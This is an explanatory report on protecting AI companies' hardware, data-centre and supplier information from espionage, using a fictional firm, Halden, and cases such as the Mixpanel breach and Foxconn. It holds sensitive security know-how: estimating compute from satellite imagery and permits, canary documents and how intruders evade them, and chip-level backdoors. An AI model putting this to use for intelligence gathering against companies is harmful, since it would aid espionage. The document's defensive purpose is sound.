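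The logistics firm may simply have been one of many targets, and SentinelLABS says it is unclear whether the intruders wanted to reach the firm's customers. SentinelOne checked its own hardware, software and network and found no sign of compromise, but that check doesn't show what the intruders learned from the logistics firm's records.

SentinelLABS also notes that some intrusions using the same malware ended with ransomware, possibly to make money, mislead investigators or destroy evidence. An apparently criminal attack on a supplier could therefore be cover for spying, although nothing suggests this happened at Foxconn.

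### Checking machines on arrival

Checks on delivered machines can find tampering that might give a spy continuing access, but not whether someone copied the drawings or the delivery list on the way.

*Acceptance inspection* means examining equipment before using it. Staff compare serial numbers and seals with the supplier's records, and may open some machines, X-ray the boards and look for parts that the drawings don't show. For AI chips, Thiergart and colleagues call for testing a sample to confirm that the host computer cannot read the chip's memory, that the chip gives valid proof of its identity, and that it refuses unsigned code.

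Inspecting a random sample of servers is unlikely to catch an attacker who alters only a few. Suppose someone has altered 10 of the 10,000 servers in a delivery. If Halden opens 100 at random, the chance that it finds at least one altered machine is only about 10%. It would have to open about 2,600 to raise the chance to 95%. If the attacker had altered 1,000 machines, opening 100 would almost certainly find one. Sampling is therefore better at detecting widespread tampering at a factory than tampering with a few individually chosen machines.

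*Firmware verification* can cover every machine. Firmware is the built-in code that starts a device and controls its parts. The manufacturer signs it, and the device or the customer checks the signature before the code runs. A valid signature doesn't prove that the code is safe, as with the October LiteLLM release. An attacker may also install an old, properly signed version with a known weakness. Halden should keep its own list of approved versions and reject the rest.

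*Attestation* lets a company check firmware remotely. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for that key. The key never leaves the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of its firmware. Halden's checking server then sends the chip a new random number, which prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. The chip signs the number together with the hash, and Halden checks the signature against the certificate and the hash against its approved list. If either check fails, Halden doesn't send the machine any passwords or model files.

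Attestation shows which chip responded and what code it reported, but it could miss an extra component elsewhere on the board. It is also reliable only if the manufacturer kept the keys secret and made the chip honestly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They add that commercial AI chips are not designed to resist physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for some of their protection.

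Nvidia offers an online service that checks attestation results for customers. Using such a service may reveal to its operator how many chips the customer has started and when. A large company can avoid this by running the checks on its own servers.

### Keeping designs secret at the factory

The Foxconn samples included server documents from Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard and Nvidia, which suggests that the intruders could move from one customer's projects to another's. Many of the smaller companies' documents are weaker evidence of this, because a server contains parts from dozens of firms and the specifications for those parts are normally included with the design.

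AI companies that supply their own designs can use the contract to require a factory to keep their work separate from other projects. They should ask about test equipment in particular, because factories tend to share it between projects. Separate production areas also help against visitors and staff with cameras, but usually only large customers can get them.

Halden could also give each supplier only the drawings for the parts it makes. The firm that makes a bracket needs the bracket's measurements, but not the drawing of the whole rack or the customer's name. Halden would remove the project name from each drawing and keep quantities in a separate order system. The contract manufacturer still has to see how everything fits together, so this mainly reduces what its sub-suppliers know. It can also cause expensive mistakes, because an engineer who can't see the neighbouring part won't notice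 that a cable has no room to bend. Halden would therefore need its own staff to check the complete design.

Deleting files after production would have kept some old material, such as Apple's rack specifications from 2020, out of the Foxconn samples. Factories have a fair reason to resist, since they need drawings for repairs and warranty claims. A workable compromise is to move finished projects to an encrypted archive and let the customer hold the key. The factory would then ask the customer for each drawing it needs for a repair, which would delay the repair by perhaps a day.

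Halden should mark the few documents that describe the complete machine, so that it can trace a leak (a later section explains how).

Halden could also make delivery less revealing by having the racks sent to a neutral warehouse and telling the haulier the final address only on the day. The contract manufacturer would then never know which data centre they went to. But Halden would pay for a second journey, and the warehouse operator would become another supplier that could leak information.

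### Whether to use a second manufacturer

The NIST text in the SL5 draft argues that a diverse supply base can make it harder for adversaries to identify and attack the supply chain. This is reasonable for sabotage, because a saboteur who corrupts one manufacturer's machines leaves the rest working. But adding a second supplier also makes secrets harder to keep, because another firm then knows the AI company's plans.

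A rough calculation can help Halden decide whether to add a second manufacturer. Suppose that each manufacturer has a 5% chance each year of a serious stoppage and a 3% chance of leaking the plan, and that the two firms' problems are independent. Adding the second manufacturer cuts the chance that Halden has nobody to build its servers from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance of a leak from 3% to about 5.9%.

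If a stoppage would cost Halden $500 million and a leak $200 million, a second manufacturer reduces expected losses from stoppages by about $24 million a year and increases expected losses from leaks by about $6 million. If a leak would cost $1 billion, the second manufacturer adds about $29 million in expected losses from leaks, and Halden would do better with only one. In this example, having one manufacturer is as good as having two when a stoppage costs about 61% as much as a leak. Nobody can estimate the cost of a leak very accurately, and the saving is smaller if both manufacturers have factories in the same earthquake zone. The calculation is still useful because managers have to say which loss they fear more.

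Halden could get part of the benefit without sharing the plan. It could keep the second manufacturer familiar with its requirements by giving it small orders for last year's server, and send it the new drawings only if the first manufacturer fails. Production would then restart after perhaps a couple of months instead of immediately, but in most years only one firm would know the plan.

AI companies have little choice of supplier for the most advanced chips and memory, because so few firms can make them. The SL5 draft accepts that some markets are too small for supplier diversity and calls for other protections there. An AI company that depends on TSMC and SK hynix is probably better off focusing on what it tells them and when.

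### Asking for security features years ahead

Buyers have to request attestation and encrypted links between chips before *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the foundry, even though the request reveals something about their plans. A company that wants a chip with these features in 2029 may have to request them in 2026.

How much a security request reveals to a chip designer depends on its wording. A request that the host computer be unable to read the chip's memory addresses a threat that every AI developer faces. A request for encrypted links among 200,000 chips at a stated speed, by March 2029, reveals the size and date of a future machine. Halden should start with the first kind and copy the wording from a public document, such as the SL5 draft, so that its request looks like everyone else's. The designer will eventually need performance figures, because encryption takes up space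 on the chip and can slow it down. Halden could give a range and let only a few named engineers see it.

A joint request from several developers would hide whose plan it was, and a chip maker would take it more seriously. But the developers are competitors, so their lawyers would have to make sure they discussed only security features, not volumes or prices. The group might also leave out the feature Halden needs most, because groups tend to agree on features that all their members want.

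Halden may not have to ask the chip maker for some features. The SL5 draft suggests limiting a chip to a small set of programs, each of which combines many steps and has passed a check that it can't be used to leak data. This needs no new hardware, so Halden would not have to tell the chip maker anything. But its engineers would have to write and check those programs, and researchers who want to try a new method would have to wait for an approved program. That might be acceptable on machines that run a finished model for customers, but it would be a serious obstacle on machines used for research.

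## Companies that build, power and run data centres

A data centre is harder to hide than an order for the machines inside it. The 250-megawatt example site in Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* covers 157 acres. The owner of such a site needs permits and a grid connection, and anyone can buy a satellite photograph of it. A foreign intelligence service can therefore learn a lot without approaching a supplier, but it would need the suppliers for details that aren't public, such as cable routes, passwords for the cooling system and the names of technicians.

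### Who learns what, and when

Many AI companies don't own the buildings they use. A *colocation company* rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines, while a cloud company usually owns the machines too and rents out computing time. The times below are rough estimates.

| Supplier | When it learns | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Before any announcement | Location and acreage, and sometimes who is behind the buyer |
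| Electricity utility | Years before opening | Power requested for each year; later, actual use by the hour |
| Architects and engineers | 1 to 3 years before | Complete drawings, including doors, cameras and cable routes |
| Makers of cooling and power equipment | 1 to 3 years before | Number and size of units, and so the heat and power of the site |
| Builders | During construction | Drawings for their trade, the schedule, who works on site |
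| Network carrier | Months before | Where cables enter, their capacity, which other sites they reach |
| Maintenance firms | As long as the site runs | Faults, temperatures and power use, often through a remote connection |
| Cloud or colocation company | Throughout | Most of the above, and how much each tenant uses |

An AI company whose plans are at risk may be several contracts away from the people who hold the drawings. At a large site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres. OpenAI would have to rely on the flow-down terms described earlier to bind an electrician working there.

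### What anyone can find out lawfully

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a site's computing power from outside. They find sites through announcements, news reports and satellite images of freshly cleared land. They then distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They get much of the remaining information from permits. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives their number and capacity and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

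Epoch AI bases the estimate mostly on cooling, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. It counts the cooling units and measures their fans, then uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat each unit can remove. It multiplies this by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers and the equipment that connects them. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated that seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, could provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied.

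Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site it puts at 100 megawatts therefore probably has between 71 and 140. Epoch adjusted its model after comparing it with known sites, so the error may be somewhat larger at other sites. Its researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Wisconsin building for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. On December 3, 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

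Epoch AI used much more than pictures to study the Abilene site. An air permit application included blueprints of the first two buildings, and a state filing gave the date when four data halls were due. A construction firm's published profile of the project described the substations. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, the figure Crusoe had already reported. The researchers also looked at parked cars to judge whether a building was in use.

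Several of these facts came from suppliers' own publicity, which a contract can restrict. Utilities also publish details. In July 2024, the utility in Memphis marked two substations for xAI's Colossus data centre on a satellite image and gave their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that when a third substation appeared, similar in size to the larger one, an outsider could infer roughly another 150 megawatts.

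Misleading announcements don't hide much from anyone who can get satellite images. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and coarser ones are free. Large states have their own satellites and presumably knew most of this before Epoch AI published it.

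### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an analyst learns that Halden, the fictional AI company from earlier sections, has 100 megawatts for its AI racks. If each rack holds 72 chips and uses about 125 kilowatts, the sum is short:

100,000 kW ÷ 125 kW = 800 racks

800 × 72 = 57,600 chips

The rack figure is about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's *Hardware* page gives approximately 120 kilowatts for the GB200 rack, and Lenovo lists 136 kilowatts for the newer GB300, of which liquid cooling removes 118. The figure is much too low for the next generation, Vera Rubin. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives 227 kilowatts for a rack with the same number of chips, 72.

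The answer also depends on what the 100 megawatts covers. Epoch AI multiplies the AI servers' power by 1.14 to account for storage and network equipment outside them. It assumes by default that cooling and electrical losses then add about 20% at the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. The last two columns of the table apply these allowances to a site that draws 100 megawatts in total.

| Rack | Power per rack | Chips, if the AI racks get all 100 MW | Whole site, 20% overhead | Whole site, 40% overhead |
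|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 120 kW | 60,000 | 43,900 | 37,600 |
| Working figure | 125 kW | 57,600 | 42,100 | 36,100 |
| GB300 | 136 kW | 52,900 | 38,700 | 33,200 |
| Vera Rubin | 227 kW | 31,700 | 23,200 | 19,900 |

An analyst who knows only that a site draws 100 megawatts could therefore reasonably estimate anywhere from 20,000 to 44,000 chips. The lower number doesn't mean less computing, because each Vera Rubin chip can do considerably more computation than a GB200 chip. Epoch AI usually infers the chip generation from the site's owner and opening date, assuming that chips come into use about three months after they are sold.

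Power settings also make it harder to estimate from a site's power how many racks it holds. Nvidia advertises software and site designs that fit up to 40% more chips into the same power supply by moving unused power between racks. Its 250-megawatt example site has 1,536 racks on a load of 240 megawatts, or about 156 kilowatts per rack including cooling. Someone who assumed 227 kilowatts per rack would estimate fewer than 1,060 racks.

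### What a company can still hide

At this scale, nobody can hide where a site is, how many buildings it has, roughly how much power it can use, or, to within a few months, when it opens. Halden would waste money binding a builder to secrecy about any of these once construction has started. The facts below are still worth protecting.

The roof hides the *internal layout*, but before it goes on, an image of the foundations might show how many rows of racks the hall will hold, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Halden also has to keep its floor plans out of permit applications, because the Abilene blueprints came from a permit application.

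*Network routes* are mostly underground, and the carrier's maps are the main record of them. A spy who got these maps could see which sites work together and where to tap or cut a cable.

The *hardware mix* affects the chip count more than the error in the power estimate does. Going from GB200 to Vera Rubin racks changes the count by a factor of 1.9, compared with a factor of 1.4 for the error in Epoch AI's power estimate.

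*Security systems*, such as cameras, alarms and guards' schedules, appear in drawings and contracts but only partly in photographs.

Only a rough *schedule of use* is visible from outside. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI used the blur of moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars outside to judge whether buildings in Inner Mongolia were running. These signs can't show whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, but the utility's hourly readings might, because a large training run tends to use power in a recognisable pattern.

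Which AI company uses a data centre can also stay secret, at least for a while. Epoch AI says it often doesn't know who rents a given site, or how much of it they rent.

### What suppliers hold, and what intruders have taken

A *building management system* controls cooling, electricity, alarms and often doors. An intruder who can read it sees how much heat each hall gives off from hour to hour, and can therefore tell when Halden starts using new machines. Equipment makers often keep a remote connection to their chillers, generators and batteries to diagnose faults. A recruiter for an intelligence service can use staff lists and visitor records to learn which technician enters which hall.

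Some public cases involve this kind of supplier, but none shows a state using a builder or maintenance firm to learn an AI developer's plans.

The clearest case with a suspected state behind it is an intrusion of more than 300 days at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, an industrial security company, described it in March 2025 and linked it to Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government says works for China. The intruders looked for operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid. Nothing suggests that they were interested in a data centre, but a utility that supplies one would keep similar files about it.

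Bloomberg reported in February 2023 that unidentified hackers had obtained customers' logins to the support websites of two colocation companies, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in Singapore. The customers included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Both companies denied that the logins put customers' computer systems at risk. That may be true, but a support website can still show who may visit a building and what equipment needs repair.

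In 2013 two researchers from the security firm Cylance got into the building management system of a Google office in Sydney. A contractor had set up the system, and the researchers got in through software that had not been updated. They could see floor plans and the routes of water pipes. They told Google, which disconnected the system. The building was an office rather than a data centre, but a spy could have used the same method.

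Other warnings describe what could happen. In April 2025, Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese sabotage and espionage, partly because many of their critical components come from China. Its researchers said they had heard of one theft of intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre, but they named neither the company nor the thief, so outsiders can't check the claim. RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists supply-chain attacks among 38 ways to steal them. Some of these methods may never have been used against an AI company.

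### The reports of hidden radios in Chinese inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Data centres increasingly have large batteries on site, so they may need inverters too.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. One of its two unnamed sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained such devices, including cellular radios. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and the internet, and a hidden radio could bypass it. Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined, according to the version published by TechCentral.

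Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and named sources. The US Department of Energy later had its laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. They found two whose communications differed from the official documents, and judged both differences unintentional and harmless. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the department found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. The department also said that gaps in the paperwork could be innocent, because the documents often cover only the communication functions that are switched on.

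Inspecting 30 inverters can cast doubt on a widespread practice but can't rule out a rare one. If one inverter in ten had a malicious radio, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 30 would be about 4%. If one in a thousand did, it would be 97%. The inspection covered only inverters, so it doesn't settle the claim about batteries.

Ordinary, documented connections are a better-established risk than hidden ones. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. No state was accused, and disabling the inverters did not require a hidden radio. An AI company should find out which of its electrical equipment the maker can reach remotely, and block those connections whether or not they appear in the manual. A radio inside a metal cabinet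 is harder to block than a cable, so Halden could also scan for unexpected signals after installation.

### Limiting what builders and maintenance firms can reach

Halden can release its drawings in stages. Bidders would get only the floor area, loads and dates they need to set a price. The winner would get the drawings for its own trade, and a separate firm would design the cameras and alarms. Staging is harder because modern builders work from a shared three-dimensional model, usually on a hosted service, so that a pipe doesn't end up where a cable tray should go. Halden could let each trade see its own parts in detail and everyone else's as plain blocks. A few trusted engineers would still need the full model, and someone would have to remove each firm's access when its work ends.

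Building controls should be on their own network, with no route to the computers that train models. An intruder who got in through a chiller could then read temperatures but could not reach the research files. Data centres increasingly connect the two, however, because operators save power when the cooling system and the computers exchange information. Nvidia sells a system for this called DSX Exchange. A reasonable compromise is a one-way link that passes temperature and power readings to the computing side and carries nothing back. An intruder in the building controls could still send false readings but could not read files. Halden would lose some efficiency, because the cooling system could not prepare for a job before it started.

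Remote maintenance links can stay closed until someone needs them. If 30 firms have permanent connections to the site, their links are open for a combined 262,800 hours a year. If each firm needs only two three-hour sessions a month, that total could fall by more than 99%, to 2,160 hours. For each session, an employee of Halden or the site operator would open the link to one machine, record the technician's screen and close the link afterwards. Faults at night are the main problem, because densely packed racks can overheat within minutes. Someone on site therefore has to be able to open a link at any hour, or switch to spare cooling while the technician connects. Recording the screen doesn't stop malware that is already on the technician's laptop, but it helps investigators see what the malware did.

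Screening every construction worker is impractical when thousands of people pass through a site. Halden could screen those who install security systems and network cables, and everyone who enters a data hall after the first machines arrive. Visitors would need an escort who understands the work well enough to notice if they open the wrong cabinet.

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for two authorised people to be present in the most secure areas at all times, so each maintenance visit there needs two escorts. If there are 12 visits a day and each lasts four hours, escorting them takes 96 staff hours, or 12 eight-hour shifts. A layout that keeps some maintenance work outside these areas can reduce this. Nvidia's design, for example, puts the units that supply coolant to the racks in separate galleries, which makes it easier to restrict entry to the halls. If eight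 of the 12 visits never went beyond the gallery, only the other four would need escorts, which would take four shifts.

In a shared building, Halden should ask the operator to provide locked areas and separate network equipment, and to keep other tenants from seeing its camera recordings and support tickets. It should also find out who can see its electricity meter readings, because the operator needs them for billing but its sales staff don't. Renting a whole building costs more and avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't reduce what the operator knows.

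### Rules borrowed from secure government buildings

American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in rooms that meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The SL5 draft applies some of its rules to AI data centres. Any system with network access to protected models or secrets would have to be in a *Red Zone*, and other work would take place in a *Black Zone* with no network connection to the Red Zone.

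The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with protection wherever a pipe, duct or cable passes through. The zone has no windows unless safety codes require them. Sound insulation stops people from listening through the walls, and every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an employee in. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

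The rules also cover *TEMPEST*, the government's name for protection against signals that equipment gives off by accident. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and special power equipment stops outsiders from learning about the computers' work from small changes on the electricity line. The rules forbid wireless devices. The utility would still know the site's total consumption, so these measures hide the details of the work better than its timing. Large batteries can also smooth out rapid changes in demand, but they can't hide a month of heavy use.

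Halden would have to decide all this before construction. Shielding has to be continuous, so adding it later could mean emptying the hall, taking out pipes and cables, and shutting down machines worth billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues also want security to influence the choice of site, since fences and controlled areas around the Red Zone need land. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so a company that wants to reach SL5 in 2029 would need to settle the design by about 2027. The government rules also call for a construction security plan, which covers the workers, materials and drawings on the building site and may be the most useful part of the rules for a company worried about its builders.

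The rules in ICD 705 were written mostly for offices and meeting rooms, and it is unclear how well they suit a hall that needs enormous cooling pipes. Thiergart and colleagues accept that ICD 705 may need updating and adding to for AI data centres. They also let the choice of rules depend on the threat, so a company worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys could apply fewer of them than one that also wants to protect research ideas or prevent sabotage.

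Few companies will pay for such a building while their competitors use ordinary ones. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that a single company can't justify commercially, and shielded halls are a plausible candidate. It would be cheaper to build only one hall to the full standard and use it for the most sensitive work.

### Secrecy and the neighbours

Residents near a data centre have good reasons to want some of the same facts a spy wants. They breathe the exhaust from its generators, may share its water supply, and may help pay for new power lines. Regulators can't judge an application if they don't know how much power and water the site will use.

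Openness has also exposed breaches of the rules. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but an aerial photograph taken by April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. A confidential filing would probably not have revealed the problem, because the extra turbines were not listed in the filing.

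Companies have sometimes used commercial secrecy to withhold facts of little use to a spy. The city of The Dalles, in Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from getting Google's water figures, which the city called a trade secret. The city gave up in December 2022, and the figures showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of its water. An analyst could use a yearly water total to check an estimate of a site's power, but Epoch AI's method produces a similar estimate without it.

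The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed or frequent data. Hourly electricity readings could reveal when a training run starts, and a floor plan attached to a noise permit would help an intruder without helping residents understand the noise. Halden could reasonably publish yearly electricity and water use, peak demand, and the number and type of generators, and ask regulators to keep drawings and hourly readings confidential. The regulator could still leak them, and public-records law may force it to release them, so Halden should send only the drawings the regulator needs for its decision.

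A company can also lose a site by being secretive about it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists political opposition among the obstacles to OpenAI's building programme, citing a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and protests in Michigan. Not all of that opposition is about secrecy, but residents who can't find out how much water a site will use have little reason to assume it won't use much.

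## Detecting a leak at a supplier and responding to it

Some suppliers will leak however carefully an AI company limits what they know, and the company often finds out late or never. The theft happens on computers the company can't watch, and copying a file leaves the original in place. For example, unidentified attackers used the TanStack malware to download the source code of Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana Labs could still tell its users that nobody had altered the code and that they didn't need to do anything.

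A state that has stolen a company's roadmap has good reason to keep quiet, because it gains most if the company carries on with the same plan. Criminals, by contrast, often reveal a theft by demanding money. Some leaks also leave no trace on any computer, such as when a supplier's engineer talks too freely at a conference. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers at every level could feasibly get research secrets through people.

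### The available signals

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's notice | Breaches the supplier has found | Intruders it hasn't noticed; anything outside its duty to report |
| Bulk-export alerts | Someone copying thousands of records | A patient thief who takes a few files a day |
| Marked documents | Theft or publication of particular files | Theft of other files; facts retold in new words |
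| Monitoring of leak sites | Criminals who publish or advertise | Spies, and criminals who sell privately |
| Government warnings | Campaigns that agencies can see from the attackers' side | Whatever the agencies can't disclose |
| Inside knowledge in a phishing email or a rival's product | Leaks that someone has already used | Leaks that nobody has acted on yet |

Claims on leak sites need checking. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, looked into data that supposedly came from the clothing company Carhartt. In *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, he warns against taking criminals at their word, though he adds that the mistake may not have been theirs.

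Government agencies sometimes watch attackers' servers and can learn of a theft before the victim does. Their warning to the AI company may contain little more than a list of internet addresses. The company then has to pass the list to its suppliers, who can search their logs for those addresses if the logs go back far enough.

When an outsider knows something confidential, the inventory of suppliers helps to trace where the information came from. Suppose an engineer at Halden, the fictional AI company from earlier sections, gets a phishing email that mentions the project name Juniper and a faulty pump in the second data hall. According to the inventory, the events agency knows the name and the cooling installer knows about the pump, but no supplier knows both. Either two suppliers have leaked or the leak is inside Halden, so the security team should check Halden's own email first. A rival's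 similar product is much weaker evidence of a leak, because competing laboratories often have the same idea at about the same time.

### Marked documents

A *marked document* is a file that a company alters slightly for each recipient, or fits with an alert, so that it can detect and trace a leak. If Halden writes two versions of each of ten sentences in a plan, it can make 2^10, or 1,024, different copies, enough for 600 suppliers. When a page appears online, Halden compares the wording with its records to find out whose copy it was. The mark disappears if a spy paraphrases the plan, and anyone with two copies can find the differences by comparing them.

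Marked facts are harder to remove. If each supplier knows the project by a different name, a journalist who asks about "Juniper" probably got the name, directly or indirectly, from the supplier that uses it. Halden could also give suppliers different dates, but people who work to a false date make expensive mistakes.

A file with an alert contacts Halden's server when someone opens it and sends the time and the computer's internet address. A careful intruder can avoid this by opening stolen files on a computer with no internet connection. Halden can also plant a password that opens nothing but raises an alarm when anyone tries it. This catches attackers who test the passwords they find, but not spies who only read the files.

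Inventing a customer may be the best-value way to detect a leak at a supplier. Halden could add a fictional customer to one supplier's records, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Nobody outside the supplier would have an honest reason to write to that address, so a phishing email sent there suggests that the records have leaked. This works even if the thief read the records offline.

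Alerts are useful only if most of them are real. Suppose Halden places one alert file with each of 40 suppliers, 3% of the suppliers leak each year, and half of the thieves open the file while online. Halden would get 0.6 genuine alerts a year. If a virus scanner or backup program also triggers each file's alert once every two years, Halden would get 20 false alerts a year. Only about one alert in 34 would be real, and staff would soon stop checking them. If ignoring alerts from suppliers' own scanners cut the false alerts to one a year, more than a third of the remaining alerts would be real, but Halden would miss an intruder who opened the file on the scanner's machine.

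### The Mixpanel incident of November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel, which collects usage statistics, on the site where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. The first date below comes from Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*, and most of the others come from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the previous dated step |
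|---|---|---|
| November 8 | Mixpanel detects a campaign of phishing text messages | |
| November 9 | Mixpanel learns that an attacker has got in and exported a dataset | 1 |
| Not published | Mixpanel tells OpenAI that it is investigating | Unknown |
| November 25 | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the affected dataset | 16 |
| November 26 | OpenAI publishes its notice and is contacting affected users | 1 |
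| December 19 | OpenAI corrects its description of the affected users | 23 |

The dataset may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the dataset did not include chats, requests to its models, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or identity documents. An intelligence service could use such a dataset to choose which OpenAI customers to phish, but would learn almost nothing from it about OpenAI's next model.

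If the export came after the text messages, a limit on exports might have kept the dataset small, but only Mixpanel could have set that limit.

The best chance to act sooner was in the 16 days before OpenAI received the dataset. Outsiders can't tell which company caused the delay, because OpenAI did not publish the date of Mixpanel's first message. As soon as that message arrived, OpenAI could have stopped sending data and checked which details its own web pages passed to Mixpanel. It could then have warned users about phishing before it had the dataset, at the risk of worrying many people whose data was safe. OpenAI gave no date for removing Mixpanel from its products, so it may have done some of this early.

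OpenAI published a notice one day after it got the dataset, but 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the export. The notice at first mentioned only users of the API, the service that lets developers' programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI added 23 days later that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had sent requests to the help centre. It said it had already contacted all affected users individually. A complete list of the pages that sent data to Mixpanel would probably have prevented the mistake in the original notice.

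Mixpanel listed ten steps in its response, including password resets for all employees and a review of export logs, but did not describe what the attacker took. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that OpenAI gave more detail than Mixpanel did. A customer that relied only on Mixpanel's public notice would have learned little about which of its own data was exposed.

Nothing in these accounts links the breach to a state. *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity* (Paganini, 2025) reports that in December, hackers tied to the criminal group ShinyHunters tried to extort Pornhub with data allegedly taken from Mixpanel. Mixpanel did not believe the data came from the November incident. It said a legitimate account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023, according to TechNadu's *Pornhub Premium User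 Data Exposed Allegedly Due to Third-Party Mixpanel Breach*. Pornhub said it had not used Mixpanel since 2021, according to Cyber Daily. If both dates are right, Mixpanel still held the data two years after Pornhub stopped using the service, and an account at Pornhub's parent company could still open it.

### The response, in order

Halden should cut the supplier's access first and stop sending it anything new. It should suspend the supplier's accounts rather than delete them, because deleting an account may also delete its history. Police or an intelligence agency watching the intruder may ask Halden to wait, because a sudden cut-off warns the intruder. Halden should agree only if it can limit what the intruder reaches in the meantime.

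Next, it should replace every key and password the supplier held, including those in support tickets and old emails. Someone then has to try the old keys to confirm they no longer work. LiteLLM's second breach began with a key that the company had meant to cancel months earlier.

Evidence disappears quickly, so within the first hour Halden should ask the supplier to keep its logs and to copy the affected machines before rebuilding them. Halden should ask by phone, because an intruder reading the supplier's email would learn of the investigation from an emailed request and could plant a new backdoor, as in one BRICKSTORM case.

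Halden can then work out what the supplier held. Suppliers tend to report what they know an intruder took, which may be a small part of what the intruder could reach. A supplier's statement that it found no evidence of copying is reassuring only if its logs would have recorded copying. OpenAI was fortunate to get the actual dataset. In most spying cases nobody can produce one, so Halden should assume that the intruder has every file from the parts of the supplier's systems the intruder entered.

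Halden should also warn other suppliers whose access the leak has made easier to abuse. Details from the Mercor breach reportedly helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview. The warning can be short. For example, Halden could tell its model testers to report any message that uses a certain project name, without explaining where the name leaked.

Notifying customers and authorities comes last in this order, but some legal deadlines are short. European data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. A stolen floor plan usually contains no personal data, so Halden may have no duty to report it, but it should still tell the national counterintelligence service, which may know of other victims. Customers need advice that fits the leak. OpenAI warned its users about phishing but did not tell them to change their passwords, because the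 attacker had not obtained any.

### Assessing the damage when a secret can't be replaced

After its roadmap leaks, Halden should assume that a rival has all of it and estimate how long the information will stay useful.

The eight-month halving of computing needs that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report gives a rough answer for training methods. If a stolen method cuts the computing power needed by a factor of *f*, other laboratories would normally achieve the same saving after

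8 × log₂(*f*) months

A method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of four is worth about 16 months of ordinary progress, and one that cuts it by a factor of 1.5 is worth less than five. If Halden has already used the first method for ten months, the thief gains about six months. These estimates use an average trend that ends in 2023, so progress may be faster now, and a particular idea could stay secret for years or appear in a public paper next week. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall as algorithms and hardware improve and knowledge spreads.

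Halden can still change some of the facts that leaked.

| Leaked fact | How long it helps a spy | Possible change | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project and machine names | As long as Halden uses them | New random names | Almost always |
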